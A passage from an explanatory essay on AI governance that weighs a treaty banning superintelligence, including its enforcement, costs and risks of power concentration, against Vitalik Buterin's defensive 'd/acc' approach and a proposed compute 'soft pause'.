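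The Chinese government also worries about different dangers. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in September, he put deepfakes and manipulation that could upset social stability first, and cyberattacks second. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he didn't mention extinction. A treaty based on fear of extinction may therefore be a poor place to start. The United States and China have a more obvious common interest in stopping criminals from using AI to attack banks or make pathogens. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can gain from cooperation on safety without trusting China, sharing models or slowing down.

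### What a ban could cost

An authority that could inspect every large computer would have enormous power. It might favour its strongest members or give them secret exemptions. The developers with the best models when a ban began would also keep their advantage, and a pause would raise barriers for newcomers, according to Fudan University's analysis. Supporters can answer that a ban on everybody would prevent anyone from having a superintelligence, whereas a race could leave one company or government in control of the only one. This answer is good if the authority only keeps chips idle, but much weaker if it also does its own research.

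Monitoring would not affect most people at first. Nine of the best chips of 2024 together cost more than $200,000, so few households have them. But if better methods allowed people to train dangerous models on ordinary gaming computers, a treaty would work only if governments monitored those too. That possibility is a reason for supporters to act early and for critics to worry about how far monitoring would extend.

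Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing the treaty might require force. If a country kept building a forbidden data centre after warnings, they think other powers should sabotage or bomb it, even if that country had nuclear weapons. They hope a clear threat would make an attack unnecessary.

Whether an attack is justified depends on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose bombing it carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. Leaving the data centre alone is worse only if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of killing all eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance far higher, but the country that owned the building would disagree. The intelligence might also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Even a successful strike can fail to end a programme. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam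 Hussein began a larger nuclear programme in secret.

A ban on superintelligence would also delay or prevent whatever only superintelligence could provide, such as the rejuvenation medicine in Bostrom's models. People could still use today's AI, which businesses and hospitals have barely begun to adopt. The loss depends on how long the ban lasts, and the Statement's conditions might never be met, given that LeCun and Bengio still disagree about the danger after decades in the same field. But a ban with a fixed end date would let people build superintelligence after that date whether or not anyone had learned to control it.

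### Strengthening defences instead

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for speeding up the technologies that protect people. He names this approach *d/acc*, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that when attack is easy, people must choose between frequent disasters and a ruler strong enough to prevent them, whereas small communities can stay safe and free in places that are easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland. Governments and companies should therefore favour inventions that help defenders, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software mathematically proved to be secure.

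Buterin's approach is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience, but he takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously. It also suits a world with open-weight models, because defences still work when a model can't be recalled.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access to about 40 organisations, and later about 150, so they could repair the flaws first. But the head start was short. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries had concluded that they could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users.

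Security fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser. Faster updates would solve much of this problem, since the danger is greatest between a fix's publication and its delivery to users.

Biological defences take much longer to build. Cities can't put good air filters in every school and office in six months, and filters don't stop viruses that spread by touch. Defences may also do little against a superintelligence that can find weaknesses nobody has thought of.

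Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests that governments could use a "soft pause" to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured country. This would avoid some of the concentration of power that people fear from a ban. But it would need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei, and it wouldn't affect machines built without the chip.
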